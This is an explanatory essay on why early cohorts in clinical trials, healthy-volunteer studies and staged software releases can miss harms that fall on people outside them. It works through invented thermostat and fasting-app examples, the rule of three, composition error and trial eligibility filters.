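# Unrepresentative early cohorts in pilots, trials and canary releases

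## What an early cohort is and how it can miss a harm

Developers of drugs, software and AI systems usually give a new product to a small group of people, the early cohort, before they give it to everyone else. Staged exposure means releasing a product to successively larger groups, with a check before each step. Clinical trials, regional pilots and gradual rollouts of app updates all work this way. The purpose is to catch a harmful product while few people have it.

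The early cohort is rarely a fair sample of the people who come later. Healthy volunteers are fitter than patients, and a software company's employees understand its products better than its customers do. A harm that falls mainly on people outside the cohort can therefore go undetected until after general release. Late discoveries are common in medicine. *Safe Drugs Versus Innovative Drugs*, a critique of drug approval, reports that serious adverse reactions have come to light in about 10% of the drugs that reached the European and US markets. That figure includes both drugs whose trials enrolled the wrong patients and drugs whose trials were too small or too short, problems that need different remedies.

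### How staged exposure works

In this invented example, a company has thermostats in a million homes, and its engineers write new control software that learns a household's habits and lowers the heating when it predicts nobody needs it. The company first installs the software in the homes of 300 employees. After a month with no reported problems, it asks customers to volunteer, and 3,000 do. It then sends the software to 20,000 customers picked at random, 2% of the total, and compares their homes with the others. Before each step, a manager looks at crashes, complaints and energy use and decides whether to go on. Eventually every home has the new software.

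If the software switches the heating off, 300 households rather than a million spend a cold night. Staging delivers this large benefit with little effort, as long as the fault appears in those 300 homes.

Drug developers go through a similar sequence over years. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets out the usual numbers in a public guide, the FDA's *Step 3*:

- In phase 1, researchers give the drug to between 20 and 100 people, mostly healthy volunteers, to learn how the body handles it and how much of it people tolerate. Cancer drugs generally go to cancer patients from the start.
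- Phase 2 takes in up to several hundred people who have the disease. It gathers more safety data and helps researchers design the larger trials.
- Phase 3 tests for a real benefit in 300 to 3,000 patients over one to four years, and it supplies most of the safety evidence.
- Phase 4 comes after approval, when doctors are already prescribing the drug. The federal rule, reproduced in FindLaw's *Phase 4 studies*, names other doses, other groups of patients and longer use as things such studies might examine.

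The regulation allows the phases to overlap (*Phases of an investigation*, in the eCFR, the online code of US federal rules). Most drugs don't get through all three. By the FDA's figures, about 70% get past phase 1, 33% of those get past phase 2, and 25 to 30% of the remainder get past phase 3, which leaves around six in a hundred.

Software companies move much faster. Employees use the new version first, which the industry calls dogfooding. The version then goes to an opt-in ring of outside users who have asked for early versions (a ring is one of the successive user groups in a staged release). The company next sends it to a canary group, a small share of live users or traffic that serves as an early warning, and then to everyone. *Canary Release* (2014) traces the name to the caged birds that miners took underground, because gas would kill the bird before it killed the miners. Google's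 *Canarying Releases* uses the term for both the partial, time-limited deployment and its evaluation, with the unchanged part of the service as the control.

Not every company uses all four steps or follows this order. *Canary Release* lists several ways to pick the first users, including a random sample, the company's own staff and people with a chosen profile. The waiting times are short by medical standards. According to Microsoft's *safe deployment practices*, a guide for engineering teams, 24 hours in each ring is enough to expose hidden bugs in most cases.

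### Five ways to miss a harm

A harm can escape the early stages in five ways. The thermostat company could run into any of them.

1. Too few people. The software jams the valve on one rare model of boiler, which one home in 50,000 has and none of the 300 employees owns.
2. The wrong people. The software lets bedrooms cool to 14 degrees at night, which is harmless to employees in their thirties and dangerous to a customer of 85 with heart disease.
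3. The wrong conditions of use. Early testers put a sensor in every room as the manual advises, while many customers put their only sensor next to the oven and so leave the rest of the house cold.
4. Too short a time. Cooler walls collect damp, and mould appears in the second winter, long after the company finished its six-week rollout.
5. A harm that occurred but that nobody measured or acted on. Several volunteers complain of waking up cold, and the support team files the complaints under "user preference".

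The first four closely resemble entries in a table on the limits of trials before approval, in the FDA's *Clinical Therapeutics and the Recognition of Drug-Induced Disease*. The table lists small size (generally 3,000 to 4,000 subjects), a narrow population that leaves out many children and elderly people, a narrow set of medical uses, and short duration. Once a drug is on sale, doctors find new uses for it, and patients take it differently from trial participants. *Safe Drugs Versus Innovative Drugs* points out that trials follow a drug under optimal conditions and so leave out misuse and forgotten doses.

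Drug trials can also miss a harm that occurs in the early cohort, a case the FDA's table doesn't include. *An interpretable machine learning framework for adverse drug reaction prediction* describes how investigators can take a symptom to be unrelated to the drug, especially if it resembles an illness the patient already had. Patients can also drop out because of severe side effects, which leaves only patients without them in the analysis, as Degtiar and Rose (2021) describe in *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability*.

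Strictly, a cohort is unrepresentative only if it has the wrong people or the wrong conditions of use. One way to tell is to imagine a random sample of future users, the same size as the actual cohort, using the product as they ordinarily would, for the same length of time and with the same measurements. If that sample would have been clearly more likely to reveal the harm, the cohort was unrepresentative. A random sample of 300 customers would probably include some frail people and some badly placed sensors. It would probably still not include the rare boiler, six weeks would still be too short to cover a second winter, and complaints would still be misfiled.

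Degtiar and Rose use a broader definition. They include the length of follow-up and the timing of measurements, alongside people, setting and treatment, among the differences that can stop a study's results from holding elsewhere. That grouping is sensible for statisticians, but a narrower one that leaves out timing is more useful to someone deciding what to change in a release plan, because a more representative sample would not help a short pilot detect mould that appears in the second winter.

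Making a skewed cohort larger does not correct the skew. *Moving From Representativeness Toward Transportability* (Chiolero, 2026) describes two surveys of Covid vaccination in the United States in early 2021. One collected about 250,000 responses a week from Facebook users and overestimated uptake by 17 percentage points, despite its tiny margin of error. The other, a carefully built online panel, had about 1,000 responses a week and came close to the official figure. These surveys measured behaviour and did not test a product, but a developer who adds ten thousand more enthusiasts to a volunteer programme likewise narrows the margin of error without removing the bias.

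Cases often involve more than one of the five. For example, a trial that admits only a handful of elderly patients has too few of them, and its cohort is in effect made up of the wrong people.

### Who has to be in the cohort

A product also affects people who never use it. The exposed population is everyone the product will eventually affect, bystanders included. For the thermostat, it includes the customer's baby, the lodger and the visiting grandmother, none of whom agreed to anything. This is wider than what epidemiologists call the target population, the group to whom researchers wish to apply a study's results. People outside the target population can suffer terrible harm. Pregnant women took the sedative thalidomide for morning sickness in the years around 1960, and *Pharmacovigilance and bioethics* (Alvaro, Müller and colleagues, 2025) reports that the drug injured an estimated 12,000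 infants, of whom 40% died. Even a trial with a perfect sample of adult patients would have missed these injuries if no participant was pregnant or if nobody examined the children.

A subgroup is a set of people in the exposed population who share a trait, such as age, illness, language or pattern of use, that changes how much the product harms them. Such a trait is called an effect modifier. *Transportability Analyses in Comparative Effectiveness Research* (Adamson, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes traits that change the direction of an effect as well as its size, as when a product helps most people but hurts a minority.

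Coverage means that every relevant subgroup and condition of use appears in the early cohort. Statisticians call the corresponding assumption positivity. Degtiar and Rose define it as follows, where X is a person's effect modifiers and S = 1 means the person is in the study: for every value x with P(X = x) > 0 in the target population, P(S = 1 | X = x) > 0. Every kind of person in the target population must therefore have some chance of being in the study. A small cohort can meet this condition and still, by chance, include nobody over 80. A developer can observe harm to people over 80 only if some of them are actually in the cohort.

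Leaving a group out of a cohort is worse than including too few of its members. If 2% of the thermostat cohort are over 80, compared with 10% of the exposed population, an analyst can give the elderly testers more weight. If the cohort includes no one over 80, the analyst has no data from that group to weight. *Transportability without positivity* (2023) observes that eligibility criteria, the rules that decide who may enter a trial, can exclude a group entirely. A trial that bars patients with kidney disease provides no information of its own about them, however many other people it enrols.

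### When an unrepresentative cohort gives the right answer

A difference between the cohort and everyone else matters only if it affects the harm being measured. Suppose the thermostat software crashes in one home in a hundred, regardless of the residents' ages. The 300 young employees will then give the right crash rate but the wrong rate of illness from cold bedrooms, because that rate depends on age.

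According to Degtiar and Rose, when subject characteristics are the only difference between the cohort and the people outside it, bias requires that some people are more likely than others to enter the study, that the effect varies between people, and that the likelihood of entering is correlated with the size of the effect. If any of these conditions is missing, the average effect in the cohort matches the average outside it, apart from chance. The error can go in either direction. For example, heavy users may hit more faults than casual ones, in which case a cohort full of them would exaggerate the harm.

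Sikorski, Gebharter and Osimani (2025) build on the same idea in *Redefining Representativeness of a Sample in Causal Terms*, which defines a sample as representative only with respect to a particular effect. The sample must have the same causal structure as the target population and the same distribution of the factors that could distort that effect, but it may differ in everything else. Their example is efavirenz, an HIV drug tested in the United States and approved there in 1998. A gene variant that slows the drug's breakdown is much more common in Zimbabwe than in the United States, so the American participants were a poor guide to side effects in Zimbabwe, although a lower dose may make up for the difference.

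Some methodologists go further and say that a comparative trial doesn't need to mirror the population. *Pragmatic clinical trials in the context of regulation of medicines* attributes the contrary belief to a habit carried over from survey sampling, where the sample does need to represent the population. A lopsided cohort can even be the better choice. If half the thermostat testers were over 80, the company would learn far more about cold bedrooms than from a random sample with a few elderly people in it. But the same article also says that a single overall result assumes the effect is the same across the patients studied, and with a new product nobody yet knows whether that holds for its harms. An argument based on known effect modifiers is sound only for those modifiers, and the one that causes trouble is often one that nobody had listed.

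A randomised experiment in an early cohort can also miss harms that would appear in later ones. *Safe Velocity* (2019), a study of software releases at Microsoft, describes a method that runs a controlled experiment inside each ring, so that engineers compare the new version with the old one among similar users. This reliably measures the new version's effect on the people in that ring. Whether the effect will be the same in the next ring depends on how the two groups differ, and the study lists identifying such differences as one of the difficulties.

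### Why robust people often go first

Developers know that employees and healthy volunteers are unusual, and often choose them for that reason. Both groups are easier to monitor. In a typical phase 1 study, volunteers live in a clinical research unit until discharge, as Karakunnel, Bui and colleagues (2018) explain in *Reviewing the role of healthy volunteer studies in drug development*. Healthy volunteers have no disease whose symptoms could be mistaken for the drug's effects, and they enrol faster than patients. Using them also spares sick people a short study at doses too low to help.

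Consent and reporting are simpler too. A healthy adult can weigh a risk and describe a side effect, which a young child or a patient with dementia may be unable to do. An engineer who finds a bug at work can say which version was running and what happened just before. Microsoft's guide recommends starting with the users who have the highest tolerance for risk, and cites one large team that relies on an internal ring to find most of the bugs that affect users. This works well for ordinary faults, which affect everyone alike.

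Robust people may also be hurt less if something goes wrong. Karakunnel and colleagues cite an analysis of phase 1 trials at Pfizer's own testing sites between 2004 and 2011, in which 11,028 healthy volunteers received a study drug. There were 34 serious adverse events, or 0.31%, and no deaths. But in a London trial in 2006, all six healthy volunteers who received an antibody called TGN1412 fell severely ill.

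Youth, good health and expertise are also effect modifiers for many harms. Choosing people because they can withstand a fault may be ethically defensible, but it creates the correlation between selection and harm that Degtiar and Rose identify as the source of bias. A low injury rate among them partly reflects who was chosen, as well as how safe the product is. The people left out are still exposed to the product later, often with less supervision. Researchers long kept children and many women of childbearing age out of trials to protect them. Alvaro and colleagues report that, as a result, at least a third of children in hospital and 80 to 90% of pregnant women receive medicines in ways that no regulator has approved.

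## The arithmetic of harm concentrated in a few people

When nobody in an early cohort is harmed, the developer still has to estimate how much harm the product might do after release. That estimate depends on the cohort's size and how closely its members resembled everyone else. School mathematics is enough to calculate both effects.

In an invented example, a company is about to release a fasting app to 100 million users. One per cent of them, a million people, take insulin, and the app's advice makes 1 in 500 of them faint badly enough to need hospital treatment. Among the other 99 million, the rate is one in a million. Full release would therefore harm 2,000 insulin users and 99 other people, a total of about 2,100. The company knows none of these figures. It has an early cohort of 10,000 people, none of whom has fainted.

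### The rule of three

Suppose a product harms a randomly chosen person with probability p. That person escapes with probability 1 − p, and n independent people all escape with probability (1 − p)^n. The higher p is, the less likely it is that everyone escapes. The usual upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would turn up only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

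p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if none of n people show harm, the 95% upper bound on the rate of harm is about 3 in n. For the fasting app, the bound is 3 in 10,000, or 0.03%, which would mean up to 30,000 injuries among 100 million users. If a developer applies the rule to many random cohorts, the bound will fall below the true rate at most one time in twenty.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, introduced surgeons to the rule of three, crediting a 1983 paper by the Canadian statistician Hanley. They recommend the approximation for n above 30, though even at n = 20 it gives 15%, close to the exact 14%. They applied it to published series of keyhole appendix and gall bladder operations, none of which had reported a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. The upper bound on the rate of such injuries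 ranged from 0.4% to 12% depending on the series, so a surgeon's perfect record in a small series showed very little about safety.

The bound is a poor best guess, however. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss a new contrast agent for X-ray imaging that caused no serious reactions in its first 167 patients. The rule of three gives a bound of 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's known risk of 0.15%. They argue that an analyst should combine the data with what was known beforehand. They start from the old agent's risk, assume a 95% chance that the new agent's risk is below 0.75%, and arrive at a bound of 0.11% and a best estimate of 0.022%. This approach is sensible if the earlier knowledge applies to the people who will now be exposed. If the fasting company bases its starting estimate on an older app tested on the same sort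 of volunteers, it will only add more evidence about volunteers.

Both papers derive the rule for independent observations. Applying the bound to a wider public also requires a random sample of that public. If the company draws each member of the cohort at random from its future users, the derivation holds even when some people are at higher risk than others, because each draw has the same chance of picking someone who faints. If the cohort consists of people who signed up at a running club, p is the rate among people like them, and the bound applies only to that rate.

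A record showing no harm must also be accurate. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who pool medical studies, advises asking how thoroughly investigators looked for harm and how long they followed the patients before applying the rule. The rest of the calculation assumes that the company hears about every fainting fit.

### What changes when the mix of people changes

The harm rate in a mixed population is the average of the subgroup rates, with each subgroup counted according to its size:

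R = sum of (subgroup share × subgroup harm rate)

This is a standard result in probability, the law of total expectation, and Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, use the same weighted sum to define an average outcome across a population. For the fasting app:

R = (0.01 × 1/500) + (0.99 × 1/1,000,000) ≈ 0.000021

That is about 1 in 48,000. A cohort measures the same sum with its own shares in place of the population's. In practice the shares usually differ, as *Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population* (2018) notes of clinical trials, because of who is eligible and who then takes part. Suppose the company recruited young fitness enthusiasts, and only 0.05% of them take insulin. Its cohort then estimates

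(0.0005 × 1/500) + (0.9995 × 1/1,000,000) ≈ 0.000002

or 1 in 500,000. The app is the same and so is the risk to each insulin user, but the company is now estimating a rate less than a tenth of the one that matters.

The table gives the results for a random cohort, the enthusiasts, a cohort with no insulin users and a cohort in which insulin users are heavily over-represented. The fourth column gives the cohort size at which the company should expect three cases. The chance of seeing at least one case at that size is about 95%, which is the rule of three applied in reverse.

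| Insulin users in the cohort | Number among 10,000 | Chance that nobody is harmed | Cohort size needed to expect three cases | Forecast for 100 million users, from a very large cohort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (random) | 100 | 81% | 143,000 | 2,100 harmed |
| 0.05% | 5 | 98% | 1.5 million | 200 harmed |
| None | 0 | 99% | 3 million | 100 harmed |
| 5% | 500 | 36% | 30,000 | 10,100 harmed |

Even the random cohort of 10,000 will probably show nothing. This is size error: the result differs from the true rate because chance plays a large part in a small group. More people reduce it. The enthusiasts add composition error, the gap between the rate among the kind of people in the cohort and the rate in the exposed population. With two groups it equals

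(subgroup's share of the cohort − its share of the population) × (subgroup's harm rate − everyone else's)

For the enthusiasts this comes to −0.000019, so the company would miss about 1,900 of the 2,100 injuries. The expression does not depend on the cohort's size, and it is zero if the shares match or if the two groups face the same risk.

Composition error can also make the rule of three give a bound below the true rate. With 10,000 enthusiasts, the bound of 0.03% is well above the true rate because so small a cohort supports only a loose bound. Suppose the company enlarges the cohort to 200,000 without changing how it recruits. There is a 67% chance that nobody faints, in which case the rule would cap the injuries at 1,500, below the true number of 2,100. The bound should be too low at most 5% of the time, but it is now too low about two-thirds of the time, even though the larger cohort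 gives the company more confidence in it.

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives a general version of this trade-off. For any sample of n people from a population of N, the sample average differs from the population average by exactly

ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the quantity in the population, and ρ is the correlation between having that quantity and being in the sample. Random sampling keeps ρ close to zero, but when sampling isn't random, even a tiny correlation can cancel the benefit of a very large sample. Meng used a large survey from before the 2016 US election to estimate ρ at about −0.005 for people who said they would vote for Donald Trump. At that value, answers from 2.3 million people predict Trump's share of the vote no better than those from a random sample of about 400.

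The same calculation for the fasting app puts ρ at about −0.0005 in a cohort of 1.5 million enthusiasts. That cohort estimates the overall injury rate about as accurately as a random sample of 58,000 users would, and recruiting several million more enthusiasts would barely change that figure. The better-known "effective sample size" in survey statistics would not reveal the problem. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) explains that this measure accounts for the precision lost through unequal weights but ignores selection bias.

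Real surveys have lost even more. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, applied Meng's formula to the Facebook vaccination survey described earlier. In April 2021 its 250,000 weekly responses were equivalent to fewer than 10 random ones. A reply, *Big data, big problems* (2021), objects that the survey was designed to spot local trends quickly, and that its effective size for some such purposes is in the thousands or tens of thousands. This is a reasonable defence of large skewed samples for some jobs, since a million enthusiasts would quickly reveal an update that crashes every phone. But a bias that changes over time also distorts trends. Bradley and colleagues found that the Facebook survey's error was only a few percentage points in January and grew until May, so the survey also misjudged how fast vaccination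 was rising.

Developers of AI models face both kinds of error. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that a model may behave safely throughout a small beta test and still give out dangerous information once it handles billions of requests. This can happen because users ask different things after release or because there are vastly more requests. Their method addresses the number of requests by estimating how likely each test request is to produce a bad answer, even if it has not yet produced one, and extrapolating from the riskiest requests. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst case among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. The method assumes that test requests and later requests come from the same distribution, so it reduces size error but not composition error.

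### Five people, or none

The company might feel reassured by 10,000 people without a single injury, and the rule of three does put its overall bound at 0.03%. For insulin users, though, the relevant n is the number of insulin users in the cohort. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, notes that the rule works for subgroups such as age bands, with the subgroup's own numbers. The enthusiasts include five people on insulin. That is too few for the 3/n shortcut, so the exact form is necessary:

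(1 − p)^5 = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 45%

If five insulin users try the app and none of them faints, the true rate among insulin users could still be as high as 45%. At that rate, a million insulin users would suffer 450,000 injuries, fifteen times the 30,000 that the company took to be the maximum for all its users. The two figures conflict because the overall bound depends on the assumption that 1% of the cohort take insulin.

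A random cohort would contain about 100 insulin users, and if none of them fainted the bound would be about 3%, which is much better but still fifteen times the true rate. To bring the bound down to 1 in 500, the company would need about 1,500 insulin users without an injury. It would find that many among 150,000 random users or 3 million enthusiasts, but recruiting insulin users directly would be far cheaper. An analyst could instead give the existing five insulin users more weight, but each would then represent 200,000 people, and a single faint would change the estimate drastically.

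If a cohort includes no insulin users, enrolling more people who don't use insulin won't reveal the risk to those who do. Suppose the company enrolled all 99 million of its other customers. It would record 99 injuries and estimate their risk very precisely at one in a million, but its data would be compatible with any number of injuries among the million insulin users, from none to a million.

In *Addressing Positivity Violations in Extending Inference to a Target Population*, Lu and Basu (2024) use a version of the mixture formula with separate terms for people whom a study represents well, barely or not at all. Any estimate for people missing altogether requires extra assumptions, such as extrapolation from those who took part. The data do supply an estimate for a barely represented group, but it is very unstable.

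A developer can't always tell from the data alone whether a group is missing by chance or because of a rule, so the person analysing the results has to know how recruitment worked. Zivich and colleagues distinguish these two causes in studies of treatments, and the distinction also applies to recruitment. A cohort of 1,000 enthusiasts would have a 61% chance of including no insulin users, and one of 10,000 less than a 1% chance, so enlarging the cohort solves the problem when the cause is chance. If the sign-up form turns away anyone with diabetes, a cohort of any size will include no insulin users.

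Including very few people from a group can be almost as bad as formally excluding them. *Target trial emulation shows that supported causal effects of religious attendance* describes an attempt to estimate what would happen if every New Zealander who did not attend religious services began attending. Only 2 to 3% of non-attenders start attending monthly in any year. Six rounds of data, 62 background variables and machine-learning methods did not make up for having so few people who had made the change.

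### When the cohort exaggerates the harm

Composition error can also make a company overestimate harm. If 5% of the cohort took insulin, as in the last row of the table, a large enough cohort would lead the company to expect about 10,100 injuries, nearly five times the true number. This could happen if the company recruited through a diabetes clinic, or if it deliberately enrolled extra insulin users to learn about them. Such a cohort would still give much better warning than a random one, because with 10,000 people it has a 64% chance of including at least one injury, compared with 19% for a random cohort.

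Whether a cohort overstates or understates harm depends on whether the people most at risk are more or less likely than others to be in it. The vaccination surveys overstated uptake because vaccinated people were more likely than others to be in them. Bradley and colleagues found that the Facebook survey had too many white adults and people with degrees, groups that reported higher vaccination rates, but this explained only part of the error. Surveys in India also overstated uptake, and the larger one had the larger error. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* puts the average error at 37% for a survey with a median of 25,000 respondents, and at 14% for one with 2,700.

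A single cohort can understate one harm and overstate another. The fitness enthusiasts would make the app look too safe for people on insulin, but if they are also heavy users, they could make it look less reliable than it is. Calling a cohort "cautious" therefore makes little sense without saying which harm is in question.

Even a random cohort is also more likely to underestimate the harm than to overestimate it. Four times out of five, a cohort of 10,000 random users includes no injuries, and the company's best estimate from the data is zero. The rest of the time it includes at least one, which projects to 10,000 or more across all users, when the true figure is 2,100. The estimates are right on average over many cohorts, but a company that runs only one will most likely see no injuries.

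### Harm that disappears in an average

So far we have assumed that the app caused every fainting fit. People also faint for other reasons, so a developer can record every injury and still miss the pattern.

Suppose 1 in 1,000 people, whether or not they take insulin, would need hospital treatment for fainting during the test period even without the new version. The company runs an A/B test, which randomly gives some users the new version and others the old one. Each version goes to a million people, including 10,000 on insulin, and only the new one gives the harmful advice. About 1,000 users of the old version and 1,020 users of the new one need treatment for fainting. Chance alone typically moves the difference between two such groups by about 45, so nobody would notice the extra 20. Among insulin users alone, the counts are about 10 and 30. Chance would move that difference by only about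 6, so the extra 20 stand out. The cohort was large and perfectly representative, and the company had all the data it needed, but averaging over all users diluted the harm a hundredfold because only 1 in 100 took insulin.

A benefit to the majority can hide the harm completely. If the new version also reminds people to drink water, and this prevents one in twenty of the fainting fits among users who don't take insulin, the total falls to about 970 even though the rate among insulin users has tripled. A guardrail metric, a measurement whose worsening is meant to stop a release, would not stop this one if the company calculated it only across all users.

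*What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) shows that an average can conceal harm to many people. Suppose half of users renew their subscription under the old version and half under the new. The change may have affected nobody, or it may have won over every user who would have left and driven away every user who would have stayed. If a separate coin toss determines each user's outcome under each version, the average effect is still zero, but the change harms a quarter of users. An experiment can't distinguish these cases because nobody uses both versions at once.

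It can, however, put limits on the share of people harmed, and Kallus proves which limits are the tightest possible. The lower limit adds up the worsening in every subgroup that got worse, without subtracting the improvements elsewhere. The upper limit adds up, across all subgroups, the smaller of the share who did well under the old version and the share who did badly under the new one. If we leave chance aside, the fasting app's overall totals of 1,000 and 970 are compatible with no harm to anyone. Once the company separates out the insulin users, it knows that the new version harmed at least 20 of the million people who received it. The upper limit stays at about 970, since any of those who fainted might have been fine with the old version.

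Dividing users into subgroups also has limits. If the company checks several hundred traits, chance alone could easily produce a gap as striking as the one among insulin users. Even within a subgroup, comparing two averages does not identify the individuals who were harmed, as *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) points out. If the new version also saved some insulin users from fainting, it harmed more than 20. The company can only make the comparison if it recorded who takes insulin, which a fasting app may never have asked.

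## Healthy volunteers and the patients chosen for trials

Before a phase 1 trial, staff at the clinical research unit screen applicants for illness, then give rising doses to groups of three to six healthy volunteers, as Karakunnel and colleagues describe. The volunteers who pass can be very alike. *Safety of healthy subjects in first-in-human multiple-dose studies* (Jung, Braun and Wensing, 2020) pooled 12 studies in which Bayer gave people repeated doses of a new drug for the first time, mostly drugs for heart or lung disease. All 496 participants were men, with an average age of 34 and an average body mass index of 24.7, just inside the normal range. People prescribed heart drugs are mostly much older, and many are women.

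Companies pay these volunteers for their time and trouble. Karakunnel and colleagues report a worry that people who need the money will ignore the risks or give a false medical history. They also cite a review that found volunteers have other motives too, such as curiosity and a wish to help science, and that most weigh the risks. But even a few false answers could distort the results of a small trial. An applicant who hides that they take a daily antidepressant to pass the screening may have symptoms that the researchers blame on the new drug. A participant who doesn't report dizziness, for fear of losing the place and the fee, makes the drug seem easier to tolerate than it is.

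The 11,028 participants in the Pfizer trials described earlier were only 4,620 different people, who took part in an average of 2.4 trials each. Someone who felt terrible in one trial has good reason not to join another, so repeat volunteers are probably people who tolerate drugs well. *Advancing Ethics and Policy for Healthy‐Volunteer Research* says that little is known about the cumulative risk of taking part in many trials, and that reviewing trials one at a time can't account for it. Volunteers also choose among trials. In the interviews reported in *Picking and Choosing Among Phase I Trials*, one woman would refuse any study that involved a biopsy, and many participants felt safe because staff checked them so often.

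### What a low injury rate in healthy people means

The Pfizer figures come from a meta-analysis of 394 phase 1 trials of non-cancer drugs, which Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues published in the BMJ in 2015. A serious adverse event is one that kills, threatens life, disables, causes a birth defect or requires hospital care. According to Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news site, investigators linked 11 of the 34 serious adverse events to the study drug and seven to study procedures. The other 16 were unrelated to either, and four of those happened to people on placebo. Milder complaints were common, and 64% of participants had at least one adverse event, most often a headache.

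This is good evidence that volunteering for a phase 1 trial at a well-run site is fairly safe, but much weaker evidence about the safety of any particular drug. The average trial had only 28 participants, some on placebo. If 28 people take a drug and none has a serious reaction, the true rate could still be about 10%, by the calculation behind the rule of three.

The evidence is weaker still for patients. The volunteers had healthy kidneys and livers and took the drug under close observation, mostly for a short time. Emanuel and colleagues studied the danger to volunteers, so their result should not reassure an 80-year-old who takes six other medicines.

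### When the body clears a drug slowly

A standard dose can be too much for a patient whose body removes the drug slowly. For many drugs, a simple formula gives a person's total exposure:

exposure = dose / clearance

Clearance is the volume of blood that the body rids of the drug each hour. Exposure is the concentration in the blood, added up over time. Suppose a healthy volunteer takes 100 mg of a drug and clears 10 litres an hour, which gives an exposure of 10 units. The kidneys do 80% of the clearing and the liver does the rest. In a patient whose kidneys work at a quarter of the normal rate,

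clearance = (0.8 × 0.25) + 0.2 = 0.4 of normal

This patient clears 4 litres an hour, so the same 100 mg produces an exposure of 25 units, 2.5 times the volunteer's. A healthy person would have to take 250 mg to reach that level. If volunteers felt fine on 100 mg but became ill on 200 mg, the standard dose would be dangerous for this patient.

The same kidney disease would hardly matter if the liver cleared most of the drug. If the kidneys cleared only 20% of it, total clearance would fall to 85% of normal and exposure would rise by 18%. Kidney disease is therefore an important effect modifier for some drugs and a minor one for others. Phase 1 trials help researchers distinguish between the two kinds of drug.

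Companies can then check the prediction in a small dedicated study. They typically give the same single dose to healthy people and to people with kidney or liver disease, then compare the drug levels in their blood. Karakunnel and colleagues list several such studies for cancer drugs. A study of entinostat enrolled 40 people with healthy kidneys or mild, moderate or severe kidney disease, and a study of nilotinib in liver disease enrolled 27. Such a study can lead directly to a dose adjustment. In the invented example, 40 mg would give the patient the same exposure as 100 mg gives a healthy person.

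This fills a gap in coverage efficiently, but a single dose can't reveal a harm that takes months to develop. Adjusting the dose also won't be enough if the illness makes the patient more sensitive to a given concentration of the drug.

Healthy volunteers can also be harmed. In London in 2006, researchers gave six volunteers TGN1412, an antibody that directly stimulates T cells, a type of immune cell. All six were dosed at the same time, and each developed a runaway immune reaction and severe breathing failure. In Rennes in 2016, a volunteer died in a trial of the drug BIA 10-2474. Earlier volunteers had taken single doses of up to 100 mg without any safety concerns, but severe neurological effects appeared in a group that took 50 mg a day for several days. Single-dose tests in a more representative group might well have missed the danger too, because they would still have been too short.

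Deaths in phase 1 trials are rare. A speaker at a 2017 meeting on early drug trials, summarised in *EUFEMED London Conference 2017*, counted 12 reported deaths worldwide over 50 years, five of them possibly due to the drug.

### How patients get into later trials

Later trials enrol people who have the disease, but these patients still pass through several filters, which Rothwell (2005) describes in *External validity of randomised controlled trials*. A trial has external validity if its result holds for a definable group of patients in ordinary care. To enter a hospital trial, a patient must first be referred to hospital. The hospital unit and the specialist who sees the patient must both be taking part. The patient must then meet the eligibility criteria, be invited and accept.

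Rothwell gives a plausible range for the losses at each stage, which together leave anywhere from 42% to less than 0.1% of the patients known to local doctors in the trial. A low percentage is a problem when the patients who get in differ from those who don't, and often they differ from the start. In Rothwell's example of a typical blood pressure drug trial, the sample is badly skewed before anyone applies an eligibility rule. The trial is run in a hospital clinic, although hospital clinics treat fewer than 10% of people with high blood pressure. Only one of the clinic's ten doctors is taking part, and that doctor mainly sees young patients whose blood pressure is hard to control.

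The choice of hospitals and doctors can also make a treatment safer in a trial than in ordinary use, even if the trial's patients are typical. The American trial ACAS tested surgery to clear a narrowed neck artery in people without symptoms. The operation prevents strokes but can also cause them. The organisers turned away 40% of the surgeons who applied and later barred those whose patients did badly. In the trial, 1.5% of patients had a stroke or died as a result of surgery, compared with 4.3% in comparable published reports from the following years. The trial found that surgery lowered the five-year risk of stroke by about 5 percentage points, so the extra risk with ordinary surgeons would cancel more than half of the benefit.

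Eligibility criteria remove many more people. *Factors That Can Affect the External Validity of Randomised Controlled Trials* (Rothwell, 2006) cites two reviews. In the first, 41 trials at the US National Institutes of Health excluded 73% of patients on average. In the second, over 60% of 214 drug trials in heart attack patients excluded people over 75, the age group in which more than half of heart attacks occur. *Broadening eligibility criteria and diversity among patients* applied common strict cut-offs to patient records and found that 48% of cancer patients would qualify. The odds of exclusion were three times as high for people over 75 as for those under 50, and poorer, Black and Latino patients were also more likely to be excluded.

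Doctors could allow for such rules if they knew about them, but published accounts often leave them out. Rothwell cites a review of trials that had led to official alerts to US doctors. The trials had an average of 31 eligibility criteria, of which the main reports included 63% and the alerts only 19%.

Some trials remove patients after they have qualified. In a run-in period, everyone takes a placebo or the drug before the main trial begins. A placebo run-in removes people who forget their pills. A run-in with the real drug is a bigger problem for measuring harm, because investigators can drop the patients who react badly. In two trials of carvedilol for heart failure, 6% and 9% of eligible patients left at this stage because their heart failure worsened or they had other adverse events, some of them fatal. Complications were much rarer in the main phase. A doctor who looks only at the main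 results will see the risk among patients who have already tolerated carvedilol, but a patient just starting the drug has not yet been shown to tolerate it.

Investigators can also use a run-in to pick the patients who benefit most. One trial of tacrine for Alzheimer's disease started with 632 patients and kept only the 215 who had improved on the drug.

Finally, patients have to agree to take part. When researchers compared removing a breast tumour with removing the whole breast, as few as 10% of the women agreed to have their treatment chosen at random. Rothwell reports that people who join trials differ in age, sex, race, education, social class and severity of disease from eligible people who don't join, and usually have a better outlook. Even trials with loose entry criteria often recruit fewer than 10% of the patients with the disease at participating hospitals.

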